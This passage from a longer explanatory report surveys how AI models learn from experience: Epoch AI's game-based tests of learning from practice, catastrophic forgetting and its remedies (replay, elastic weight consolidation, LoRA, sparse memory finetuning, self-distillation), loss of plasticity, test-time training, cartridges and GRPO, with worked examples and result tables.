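person's learning score = best of the last two playthroughs − best of the first two

People may look like better learners than they are if they did not try to do well in their first playthroughs. Epoch AI read records of their games and found no sign of this. It also expects that beginners would have scored low at first however hard they tried.

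Suppose a person achieves 5 objectives in the better of the first two playthroughs and 11 in the better of the last two, while a model achieves 12 in a short run and 14 at the end of a long one. The model plays better throughout, but its learning score is 2 and the person's is 6. An employer who needs the work done tomorrow should prefer the model. If the game keeps changing, or the work lasts for years, the person's greater improvement may matter more.

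SpireClimb, another Epoch AI test, shows how fast starting skill has risen. It uses *Slay the Spire*, a video game in which the player builds a deck of cards and the model has to click on the right things on the screen. Chen (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, reported on 14 October that leading models could barely beat the game a few months earlier and now won over 90% of runs at the easiest setting. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the details:

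| Game and difficulty | Best result among the models | Top human players (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| *Slay the Spire*, easiest | 98% (GPT-6 Astra) | – |
| *Slay the Spire*, hardest | 20% (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 85% |
| *Slay the Spire 2*, hardest | 35% (GPT-6 Astra) | about 95% |

The original game is nearly ten years old, so models learned a lot about it in training. The sequel came out in 2026, and Astra's 35% suggests that its skill doesn't come only from remembered advice, although the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's. The rise over six months came from providers releasing new models with different weights, so it doesn't show whether any one model improves with practice. In the hardest games, the best human players are still far ahead.

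### How the harness changes the score

How well a model plays *Earthborne Rangers* also depends on when the harness compacts the conversation. In August, Epoch AI ran five models at two settings, with compaction starting at 250,000 tokens in one and when the context window was about 90% full in the other.

| Model | Effect of compacting at 250,000 tokens (percentage points) | In objectives |
|---|---|---|
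| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

GPT-5.5 played much better when the harness summarised its history sooner, which fits older evidence that models can get worse as their context grows. Fable 5 made better use of the long history. Epoch AI now runs every model at 250,000 tokens except the Fable series, which gets almost its full context window. For GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, this setting made a difference of nearly three objectives, so a small difference between two models could easily come from the harness rather than from how well they learn.

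Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the test in July, thought the set-up held models back. The auditors praised the game itself as "extremely well constructed", but found that models left contradictions in their notes and often filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. They proposed making the models reorganise their notes at regular intervals and warning them before each compaction.

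Epoch AI refused both, because it wants to know whether a model maintains its notes without being prompted. This seems right for a comparison with people at work, since employees aren't told every evening to organize what they have learned. But the results therefore show how models learn by default, and the same model might learn more with a better harness. Epoch AI accepts that its test probably doesn't show the most that models could learn.

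The auditors also wanted much longer runs. Epoch AI tried 18 playthroughs instead of ten, but stopped in September because the extra practice had little effect and cost a lot. Since models kept trying the same strategies, Epoch AI added a version in which a lead model can hand games to up to four sub-agents, which can play at the same time. The scored playthroughs unlock only after all the practice playthroughs are over.

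### The gains of autumn 2026

At the time of the audit, the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, in one of the settings Epoch AI tried, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives after ten playthroughs than after two. Other leading models gained two to three. Epoch AI attributes the improvement to better notes, since more capable models both took better notes and learned more.

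In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Google released Gemini 4 Neon in the second half of November, so this result is at most a few weeks old. Opus 5.5 isn't on the list even though it gained five objectives in October, perhaps because it did so in only one setting.

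If Epoch AI's two ways of calculating learning scores distort the comparison, they probably favour people, so the models may be even closer to people than the scores show. But the comparison covers only one game, with a baseline of 13 people. The July report concluded from flat curves that models couldn't yet learn from this kind of practice, a conclusion that held for less than five months.

The gains are mainly evidence about learning during a task. They also show that a model can keep what it has learned through many compactions, as long as it still has its notes. This learning doesn't change the model's weights, so a new copy of Fable 5.2 without those notes would start the game as a beginner. The 13 people would probably still play better than beginners if they played it again next year.

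## Training a model on new experience without erasing the old

If a firm wants every new copy of a model to start with the month's experience without relying on notes, it has to put that experience into the weights, which it can do by fine-tuning. But the weights that store a new lesson also store older ones, so training on one client's reports can damage what the model had learned about another's. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, is the main obstacle to using weight changes to match the second claimed human advantage, keeping what was learned.

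### Forgetting in a model with two weights

A model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, is enough to show the problem. It takes in two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose it has learned that the input (1, 0) should give 1, and its weights are (1, 0). The next lesson is that (1, 1) should give 0. The model currently outputs 1 for this input, so its error is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error times the input, which is (1, 1). One step with a learning rate of 0.5 gives

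(1, 0) − 0.5 · (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5)

The model now correctly outputs 0 for (1, 1), but for (1, 0) it outputs 0.5 instead of the 1 it learned in the first lesson. The weights (1, −1) would satisfy both lessons, and training on both together reaches them. Training on the second lesson alone stops at (0.5, −0.5), because the loss there is already zero and the data don't include the first lesson.

The second lesson damages the first because their inputs overlap. Both use w₁, so training on the second changes a weight that the first depends on. If the second input had been (0, 1), only w₂ would have changed. Overlap is also useful, because it lets what the model learns about "flat" carry over to "apartment". *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) attributes both the forgetting and the ability to generalise to this sharing of weights.

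Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, such as 1 + 6, until it got them all right. Then they trained it only on the sums that include a two. Its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15.

People forget much more gradually. French describes a 1959 experiment in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The old pairs faded slowly. Some animals may retain less of what they learned before. Rats that had learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8 seconds, took as long to readjust to 40 seconds as they had taken to adjust to 8. Rats that had learned both intervals during the same period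 could switch between them quickly.

### Replaying old data or protecting old weights

Replay, the oldest remedy, means continuing to train on old examples along with the new ones. In the two-weight model, suppose the software alternates between the lessons, fully correcting the error on one at a time. The weights go from (0.5, −0.5) to (1, −0.5), then (0.75, −0.75), then (1, −0.75), then (0.875, −0.875). The remaining error halves with each round, and the weights approach (1, −1). The brain seems to do something similar during sleep, when it mixes the day's events with older memories.

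Replay also works for large models. Hou and colleagues describe how to train a finished model on a new collection of text. The developer raises the learning rate again and mixes in a small amount of the original training text. Models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learned the new material this way and lost almost nothing of what they had learned before. But the developer needs the old text, and a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model usually doesn't have it. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, also object that the amount of material to replay grows with the model's experience, so each update takes more computation.

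Other methods need no old data, because they restrict which weights can move. The best known, elastic weight consolidation, dates from 2017 and adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = loss on the new lesson + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight before the new lesson, Fᵢ estimates how much the old lessons depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight model, the first lesson depends only on w₁, so F₁ is 1 and F₂ is 0. Moving w₂ therefore adds no penalty, and training reaches (1, −1) without repeating the first lesson. The method works less well in real networks, because most of their weights matter a little to many tasks.

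### LoRA adapters

LoRA leaves all the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Take a table of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. The adapter consists of two thin tables, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then uses

W(new) = W + BA

Training changes only A and B, which contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. The number 16 is the adapter's rank. An adapter of rank 1 would add a single outer product, like the one that stored a remark in the matrix M.

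The editing firm could train an adapter for each client and load whichever one it needs. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. While an adapter is loaded, though, the model can still lack skills it had before, and it can't use what it learned for one property manager when it works for the next. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a model trained with LoRA forgets less than one trained with full fine-tuning, but also learns less.

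### Changing a few hundred memory slots

Lin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tried to limit each update to the weights that store the new fact. In their model, which has 1.3 billion weights, a memory layer replaces one of the MLPs. A memory layer works like attention, except that its keys and values are trained weights instead of being computed from the text in the context window. Theirs has a million slots, and the model reads only 32 of them per head for each token.

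Updating every slot that a new fact reads still causes forgetting, because some of these slots help with grammar or general knowledge. The software therefore gives each slot a score:

score = share of this batch's reads · ln(1,001 / (n + 1))

The batch is the group of texts in one training step, and n is the number of batches, out of 1,000 batches of ordinary text, in which the model also reads the slot. A slot that the model reads in all 1,000 scores zero, since ln(1) is 0. If the model reads a slot in only five, the second factor is 5.1. The software updates the 500 slots with the highest scores and freezes everything else.

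The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, each from a batch of paraphrases. Changing 25 slots was enough for it to answer that the cat in the television comedy *Rising Damp* is called Vienna. Lin and colleagues then tested the model on general-knowledge questions it had not trained on. It had learned the new facts equally well with all three methods, but its score on the general-knowledge questions dropped by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates.

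This result, from October 2025, is strong evidence that a model can keep old knowledge while learning from a small amount of data. But the model was small and had the memory layer from the start of its training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (April 2026) adds such layers to models that have already finished their initial training, and also reports fast learning with minimal forgetting.

### A model as its own teacher

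*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, January 2026) describes a different approach, which changes the training signal and lets training adjust any weight. It relies on the model's existing ability to do many new tasks when an example is in its context window. One copy of the model, the student, gets only a question and writes an answer. Another copy, the teacher, also gets an expert's answer to that question. The software computes the teacher's probabilities for each token of the student's answer, then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

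Suppose the student is about to name a flat in the property manager's report. The teacher, which has an edited example in its window, gives "unit" a probability of 90% and "flat" 10%. The student gives them 20% and 80%. A common measure of the mismatch, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15

The measure is zero when the probabilities agree. The probabilities already nearly agree for most other words in the sentence, so training hardly changes how the model writes those words. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model towards every word of the expert's text, including words that differ only in style. On a test of using software tools, ordinary fine-tuning moved a model 1.26 units from its original behaviour by the same kind of measure, while the teacher was 0.68 units away.

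Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on chemistry questions, tool use and clinical reasoning, one after another. The model kept each skill while learning the next when they used self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training on the next began. They also taught a model with seven billion weights about natural disasters of 2025, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. They tested whether it could use the facts by asking indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year.

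| How the model got the facts | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Training to predict the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation worked almost as well as giving the model the article in its context. It used about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took four times as long. It also depends on how well the teacher learns from context. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a three-billion-weight model, but it scored four points higher with seven billion weights and seven points higher with 14 billion. Students sometimes picked up the teacher's habits, beginning answers with "Based on the text..." when they had no text.

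### When a network stops learning

A network that avoids forgetting can still fail as a continual learner if long training makes it worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training a network on thousands of small picture-sorting tasks in sequence, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th, it learned little better than a network with a single layer, although the tasks were no harder.

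Many of the network's units, its artificial nerve cells, had become almost inactive. Dohare and colleagues countered this with continual backpropagation, which adds one operation to ordinary training. The software keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness:

usefulness(new) = 0.99 · usefulness(old) + 0.01 · |output| · (total size of outgoing weights)

Continual backpropagation occasionally resets the least useful unit in a network. The unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights are set to zero so that it doesn't disturb the rest of the network. New units are exempt from resets for a while, because their zero outgoing weights would otherwise rank them as the least useful. In one experiment, a layer of 512 units had about one reset every 200 training steps. Networks with these resets kept learning new tasks.

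Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of the researchers in the 2024 study, has since founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, that the company wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. According to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The published experiments don't establish this. They tested whether networks for images and simulated robots could learn new tasks. In the experiment that added new kinds of picture, the network also kept training on the old ones, so it had little chance to forget them.

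Language models lose plasticity too. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (June 2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained models on eight languages in rotation, with five billion tokens of one language at a time. After each cycle, they measured how efficiently a copy of each model learned Vietnamese. At first, training on the other languages helped most models learn it faster. Eventually every model learned it more slowly, the smallest after the first cycle and one with 83 million weights after the seventh. The effect was fairly small, and it also appeared when they mixed the languages from the start.

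Larger models held out longer. With P for the number of weights, not counting the table that turns tokens into vectors, the decline began after about

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

blocks of five billion tokens. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The largest model in the study had 314 million weights. Extrapolated to a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, which roughly matches earlier research on models of that size. For the five trillion weights that Patel attributes to the largest models, it gives about 2,000 trillion tokens, some 20 times Patel's highest estimate of their training text. That is too long a leap to rely on, but it suggests that loss of plasticity is not what currently stops a leading model from learning a client's rules.

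### The argument that scale has reduced interference

Andrew Lampinen, whose team ran the test with fictional celebrities, argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that researchers spent years on the wrong problems. They mostly studied small networks with little prior training. A modern language model goes through very different kinds of training in sequence, first predicting web text, then imitating good answers, then earning rewards. Lampinen points out that this way of building models would not work if each stage erased the one before.

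One reason it does work is that in a wider network, the updates for different tasks tend to be closer to perpendicular, so they disturb each other less. The two inputs in the toy model are 45 degrees apart, so their overlap, measured by the cosine of the angle, is 0.71. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 0.03 for a thousand dimensions and 0.01 for ten thousand. Initial training also helps, and it helps larger models more. Lampinen suggests that larger models learn more from the same text because they retain a rare pattern until they next see it.

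This argument is persuasive about a developer's own training but weaker for a firm that wants to update a model every evening. Developers choose the order of their data and can mix old material back in, as OpenAI did in 2022 to limit the damage when it trained a model on human preferences. Scale does not always help either. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which forgetting during fine-tuning got worse as models grew from one to seven billion weights. In another study, training on new tasks eroded a model's safety training as well as its general abilities.

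Lampinen accepts that interference still occurs, but considers it less serious than models' difficulty in building new learning on old. Models often learn an entirely new field less efficiently and reliably than one would expect given the enormous number of tasks they have trained on. Replay, protected weights and sparse updates all aim to prevent damage to old learning, but none of them makes experience with one property manager useful for working with the next.

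### Twenty invented facts

Most tests of fine-tuning teach a model all the new material at once, whereas an employee learns it a piece at a time and has to retain the earlier pieces while learning later ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) imitated this by teaching Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, twenty invented facts one by one. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before starting on the next.

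One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some questions tested whether the model could recall this or recognise it in other words. Others required it to apply the fact or combine it with something it already knew, such as to work out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, the model had to draw the right conclusion, and just repeating that Zorvathine melts in the cold didn't count.

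In one condition, O'Neill and colleagues trained the model repeatedly on the same statement in two fixed formats. In another, they used 24 varied examples of each fact, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and what the fact would imply in a particular situation. They also tried distillation from a teacher model that had the fact in its prompt. After training on the twentieth fact, they tested the model on the other nineteen.

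| How the model learned each fact | Strict accuracy on the first 19 facts |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on repeated statements | 1% |
| Distillation on answers the teacher had written | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's answers, with mismatches weighted by the teacher's probabilities | 27% |
| The same, weighted by the student's probabilities | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on varied examples | 46% |

A second set of facts gave a similar contrast, with 2.9% for repeated statements and 36.8% for varied examples. As in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, distillation worked better when the student wrote the answers, but here it did worse than fine-tuning on good examples. The model's small size may be part of the reason, since Shenfeld and colleagues also found self-distillation weak in small models. Another possible reason is that the teacher for each new fact was the model as it stood after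 all the earlier updates, so any damage they had done affected the teaching too.

The next experiment separated how the model learns a fact from how it learns later facts. O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact, then ten more, and tested it on the first.

| | Ten later facts from repeated statements | Ten later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| First fact from repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
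| First fact from varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Teaching the later facts well raised accuracy by almost 38 points on average, while teaching the first fact well made no clear difference to whether the model retained it. If the editing firm carefully trained its model on the property manager's rules and then drilled it on the next client's rules one sentence at a time, the model would probably forget the property manager's rules.

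O'Neill and colleagues suggest this may be because training on one repeated sentence changes the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples. Overlap between the adapters seems to matter less than one would expect from the toy model. A penalty that pushed new adapters towards right angles with the old ones cut their already small overlap by more than half, but accuracy on the harder questions only rose from 44.4% to 46.7%, which is within the variation between runs.

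The forgotten facts seem to have left a trace in the model. Even when it failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements, it still assigned the original sentence a higher probability than before it had learned the fact. Typically, 69% of the increase in the sentence's log-probability remained. About the same share of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. The model may therefore have kept something of the old fact but answered with a newer one. O'Neill and colleagues did not manage to recover the facts themselves, so these results don't show that the knowledge was intact.

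Putting the fact in the prompt worked much better than training the model on it. After twenty updates with varied examples, the model correctly answered about 46% of the questions on applying and combining facts when it relied on its weights alone. With the relevant fact back in its prompt, it answered 77% correctly. Unlike a prompt, the updates also made the model worse at other tasks. Its accuracy on 100 unrelated questions in mathematics, general knowledge and following a format fell from 81% to 62%.

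No people took this test. Someone who heard twenty absurd facts once might remember few of them a month later, but the model had 24 examples of each fact and still lost more than half. So in 2026, a small model kept a short list of rules far more reliably in a notes file than in its weights. Lin and colleagues accept that looking facts up is the natural solution today, but they want weight updates for abilities such as programming and reasoning, where it is hard to say which stored text the model should look up.

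## Changing weights during a task, and how this compares with using context

A firm that fine-tunes its model overnight changes the weights between jobs. In test-time training, the weights change while the model is still at work. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, define it as updating the weights during use, in response to the current request or session. The model reads a stretch of input, and the software computes a loss from it, such as how badly the model predicted the text. The software then takes a gradient step, and the model continues with the changed weights:

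Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η · ∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

This is the ordinary training formula, except that the loss ℓₜ comes from whatever the model is working on.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) explains why changing weights during a task might help. A model with frozen weights has to be ready for every input it could get, which limits how good it can be at any one of them. Software that changes the weights can train the model for the one input that arrives. Statisticians did something similar in the 1970s, when they fitted a separate small model to the past cases most like each new one. The paper also compares the method to a morning commute, which gets a person to work and is practice for the next commute.

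### Training on a puzzle's own examples

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to ARC, a set of puzzles that preceded the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid.

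A few pairs are very little to train on, so the software makes more exercises from them. Each exercise uses one pair as the question, with its answer hidden from the model, and the other pairs as examples. With three pairs, there are three choices of question and two orders for the examples. A grid can also be turned or mirrored in eight ways, counting the original, so three pairs become 3 × 2 × 8 = 48 exercises. Swapping colours gives more, and Akyürek and colleagues stopped at 250. They trained a LoRA adapter on these exercises and then gave the model the real question.

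A model with one billion weights solved about six times as many puzzles this way. Leaving out the turned and recoloured grids cut the number it solved by 55%. A model with eight billion weights solved 53.0% of the public puzzles. Combined with a method that writes programs, it solved 61.9%, about as many as an average person. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes test-time training as a dominant approach among that year's language-model entries.

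Each puzzle got a new adapter, so the changes to the weights did not last beyond that puzzle. When the researchers trained one adapter for all the puzzles together, the model solved 24% fewer. The result is therefore evidence about learning from very few examples during a task, not about keeping what was learned. It is also two years old, and GPT-6 Astra has since learned the ARC-AGI-3 games with frozen weights, so strong models may no longer need to be trained during a task.

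### Memories that are small networks

Some models have a part that is trained on everything they read. The simplest case is the table M in linear attention with the delta rule. For every token, the layer takes one gradient step on half the squared error, ½|Mk − v|². The gradient is (Mk − v)kᵀ, so a step with a learning rate of 1 is exactly the delta rule.

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) generalises this by replacing the table with a small network whose weights are the layer's memory. The layer stores something by taking a gradient step and retrieves it by running the network. *Titans* (2025) uses the size of the gradient as a measure of surprise. If the memory already predicts that the client will state rents in thousands, another such rent produces almost no gradient and barely changes the memory. The first rent stated in full produces a large gradient and changes the memory more.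 Titans combines this memory with attention over a short window. Outsiders had trouble checking the results because the original came without code and left several design choices unclear, as *Titans Revisited* (2025) explains.

*Nested Learning* (2025) treats a whole model as a set of memories that update at different frequencies. Parts that update with every token can adapt to the current text, while parts that update rarely can retain older information. On this view, forgetting is a natural result of compression, since a network with limited capacity has to discard some information to store more.

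In most of these designs, the memory resets with each new text. *ATLAS* (2025) points out that typically no lasting learning or skill carries over once the memory is cleared, so it prefers the term "test time memorization". The editing firm's model would lose such a memory when somebody opened a new conversation.

### Training on a long text while reading it

Tandon and colleagues started from a model with sliding-window attention, which covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the software takes a gradient step to reduce the model's error in predicting them, so a text of 128,000 tokens takes 128 steps. Only the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers change. Each of those layers also has a second MLP that stays frozen, to protect what the model learned before release.

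Running the test-then-learn loop on an ordinary model helps very little, because the model was trained to predict text with the weights it has, not to improve after a gradient step. Ordinary training minimises the sum of ℓₜ(W₀), where W₀ is the weights at the start of a text. Tandon and colleagues instead minimise the sum of ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁), which is the total loss from the loop, so training searches for starting weights from which the later steps work well. In a small test, a model trained this way with no attention predicted text almost as well as one with full attention.

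At 128,000 tokens, the largest model, with three billion weights, predicted text slightly better than a full-attention model of the same size and processed it 2.7 times faster. Part of the prediction advantage can't come from learning, because it appears before the first gradient step. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights are better at the beginning of a text because they don't have to suit the later text too. The gradient steps matter later in the text, since a model with the same short attention window and no updates predicted worst of those compared at this length.

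The model remembers the gist and loses the details. In one test, it had to find a pass-key hidden in irrelevant text:

| Length of text | Share of text inside the attention window | Found with test-time training | Found with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6.3% | 6% | 99% |

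The model found the key about as often as one would expect if it had access to only the last 8,000 tokens, so the gradient steps seem to have stored nothing usable about the key.

The software resets the changed MLPs between documents, so this too is learning during a task. Training such a model is also slow. At 8,000 tokens, the length developers use for most of their training, it took 3.4 times as long as training a model with full attention.

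### A trained cache that can be kept

*Cartridges* (June 2025) instead keeps all the model's weights frozen and trains a small set of keys and values to replace the much larger KV cache of a long text. This set, called a cartridge, is stored as a file that the server loads whenever somebody asks about that text.

When the researchers trained the cartridge to predict the text word for word, the model could recite the text using 107 times less memory than the full cache, but it answered other questions about the text poorly. They instead had the model read chunks of up to about 4,000 tokens and write a question and an answer about each. Training then adjusts the cartridge until the model, without the chunk, gives probabilities similar to those of a copy that has the chunk in its window.

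Across the tests, the method performed as well as reading the full text while using 38.6 times less memory. At that ratio, the 328-gigabyte cache for a full window in the earlier example would shrink to 8.5 gigabytes. The method also works on texts too long for the window, because the model reads one chunk at a time. A Llama model with a 128,000-token window learned from a 484,000-token version of the Kalamang textbook and translated better than when it read only the first 130,000 tokens.

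A cartridge outlasts the task, so it can preserve what was learned. It also harms the model's general knowledge less than a LoRA adapter does. As the researchers made their adapters larger, the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 54.7% to 45.3%, while with larger cartridges it fell only to 54.3%. The model can also use two cartridges together without further training, such as one for each of two companies' annual reports.

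Training a cartridge takes about half an hour on eight H100 chips, or four chip-hours. That is worthwhile for a textbook that many people will ask about, but less so for remarks that change every afternoon, although a firm could train overnight. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the method to large document collections and also keeps the model's weights frozen.

### Reinforcement learning on the task at hand

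A model can train on a text by predicting each next word, but a task such as fixing a bug supplies no next word to predict. The model can instead learn by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts the task, receives a reward for success and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. One widely used version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), comes from a 2024 paper on the DeepSeekMath model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, so it needs no second network to estimate how good an attempt is.

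Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, of which four succeed and earn a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25. Each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

The standard deviation here is 0.43, so a success has an advantage of about 1.73 and a failure −0.58. Some versions leave out the division, which gives 0.75 and −0.25. Training then minimises

loss = − average of [advantage × new probability of the token / old probability]

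over all the tokens in the attempts. The old probability is the one the token had when the model wrote it. A gradient step therefore makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. A limit stops any one round from changing the model too much. If the limit is a ratio of 1.28, a token that started at 50% gets no further push once it reaches 64%.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including tokens that had nothing to do with the result, so it takes many attempts to pick out the ones that mattered. If all 16 attempts fail with the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A senior editor, by contrast, can say what was wrong after one attempt.

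*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (January 2026) applies reinforcement learning to a single hard problem, such as writing faster code for a chip. The researchers need only one excellent solution, so the model doesn't have to succeed on average or become good at anything else. An open model trained this way set new records on almost every problem they tried. The lasting result is the solution, and the weights are only a means of finding it. *Evolving in Thought Space* (October 2026) reduces the training needed by training only a small model that suggests broad changes, while the larger model that writes the solutions stays untrained.

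### Context and weights on the same 109 tasks

Mirtaheri and colleagues directly compared weight updates with context in November 2026. They used an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four environments: bugs in one software library, file chores in a set of apps, measurements in a simulated laboratory, and faulty queries to a financial database. The model made 16 scored attempts at each task before learning from it.

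In one condition, the software put earlier attempts back into the context window, up to about 76,000 tokens. In others, it trained an adapter and kept it from task to task, either with GRPO or with self-distillation. The self-distillation teacher saw a successful attempt or the feedback on a failed one. These are the success rates, using the best way of choosing attempts for the context:

| What the agent carried forward | Software | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
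|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights, self-distillation | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Weights, GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and self-distillation | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Context alone added 20.6 points and GRPO alone added 8.2. Adding GRPO to the context brought only another 2.2 points, not much more than chance could produce given standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 for the two averages. In one of the five task orders, the combination did slightly worse than context alone. But GRPO raised the average under all four ways of managing the context, and by 6.3 points under one that also stored failed attempts.

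These gains are evidence that a model can learn from one task to the next, but they are little evidence that it is sample-efficient. GRPO used 32 attempts per task, including 16 for practice, whereas an employee normally does each job once. The 44 database tasks therefore took 1,408 attempts, and the context condition had the same number to choose from.

The agent also picked up bad habits from the stored attempts. It stopped looking up how the apps and the laboratory worked, which saved time, but it often stopped checking its answers too. On the database, it increasingly submitted a correction without running any queries first. One app task was to split a $119 electricity bill between four people and request the shares from three of them. In one attempt, the agent with only stored attempts asked each for $31.25 and submitted at once. The agent that also had GRPO updates calculated $29.75,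 read its requests back to check them, and then submitted. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, while the agent with only stored attempts succeeded in ten.

In the detailed comparison, GRPO kept the time savings and brought back some of the checks. This is probably because the stored attempts show the agent a short route, while GRPO makes the agent less likely to take that route if it leads to a wrong answer. Mirtaheri and colleagues stress that they have not shown that the extra checks caused the extra successes.

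They also removed either the updated weights or the stored attempts from the finished agent and tested it again on tasks it had already seen. On the software library, one such agent solved 43.8% of the tasks with both, 32.1% with only its updated weights and 23.6% with only its stored attempts. So the agent kept some of what it had learned when the context was gone, although it may simply have memorised the tasks. On the apps, the updated weights alone did worse than the original ones, apparently because the agent had learned to use them alongside the stored attempts.

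### Different changes call for different updates

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, July 2026) compared eight methods on a Qwen model with eight billion weights. Most of the methods updated the model between stages, on data the researchers had prepared, so the results mainly concern keeping and revising knowledge. One method, GEPA, leaves the weights unchanged and repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, keeping the versions that score best.

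| What changes | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The field: tool use, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score in all three | GEPA improved by almost 40% in finance, then lost nearly all of it during the biology stage |
| Facts in Wikipedia, over four monthly versions | GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the original model on changed facts, with a best gain of 6.2 | With self-distillation, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 30 to 15 out of 100 |
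| Company reports from 2015 to 2020, used to predict share prices | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years, and cartridges stayed at 55–58% | GRPO got worse on both past and later years |

The self-distillation in this study used the model from the previous stage as the teacher. This explains both results, because such a teacher keeps the student close to what it had already learned, which helps in a new field but hurts when a fact has changed. GRPO depends on a reliable reward, but a share price can rise for reasons unrelated to the company's report, and GRPO then strengthens whatever reasoning came before the rise. The 62% is also uncertain, because few later years remained to test by that stage.

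GEPA learned changed facts best: its score on them rose from 18 to 24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 32 to 26. Test-time training that reset after each input could not carry learning over from one input to the next. It averaged 46.9% on the share prices, where guessing would give about 50%.

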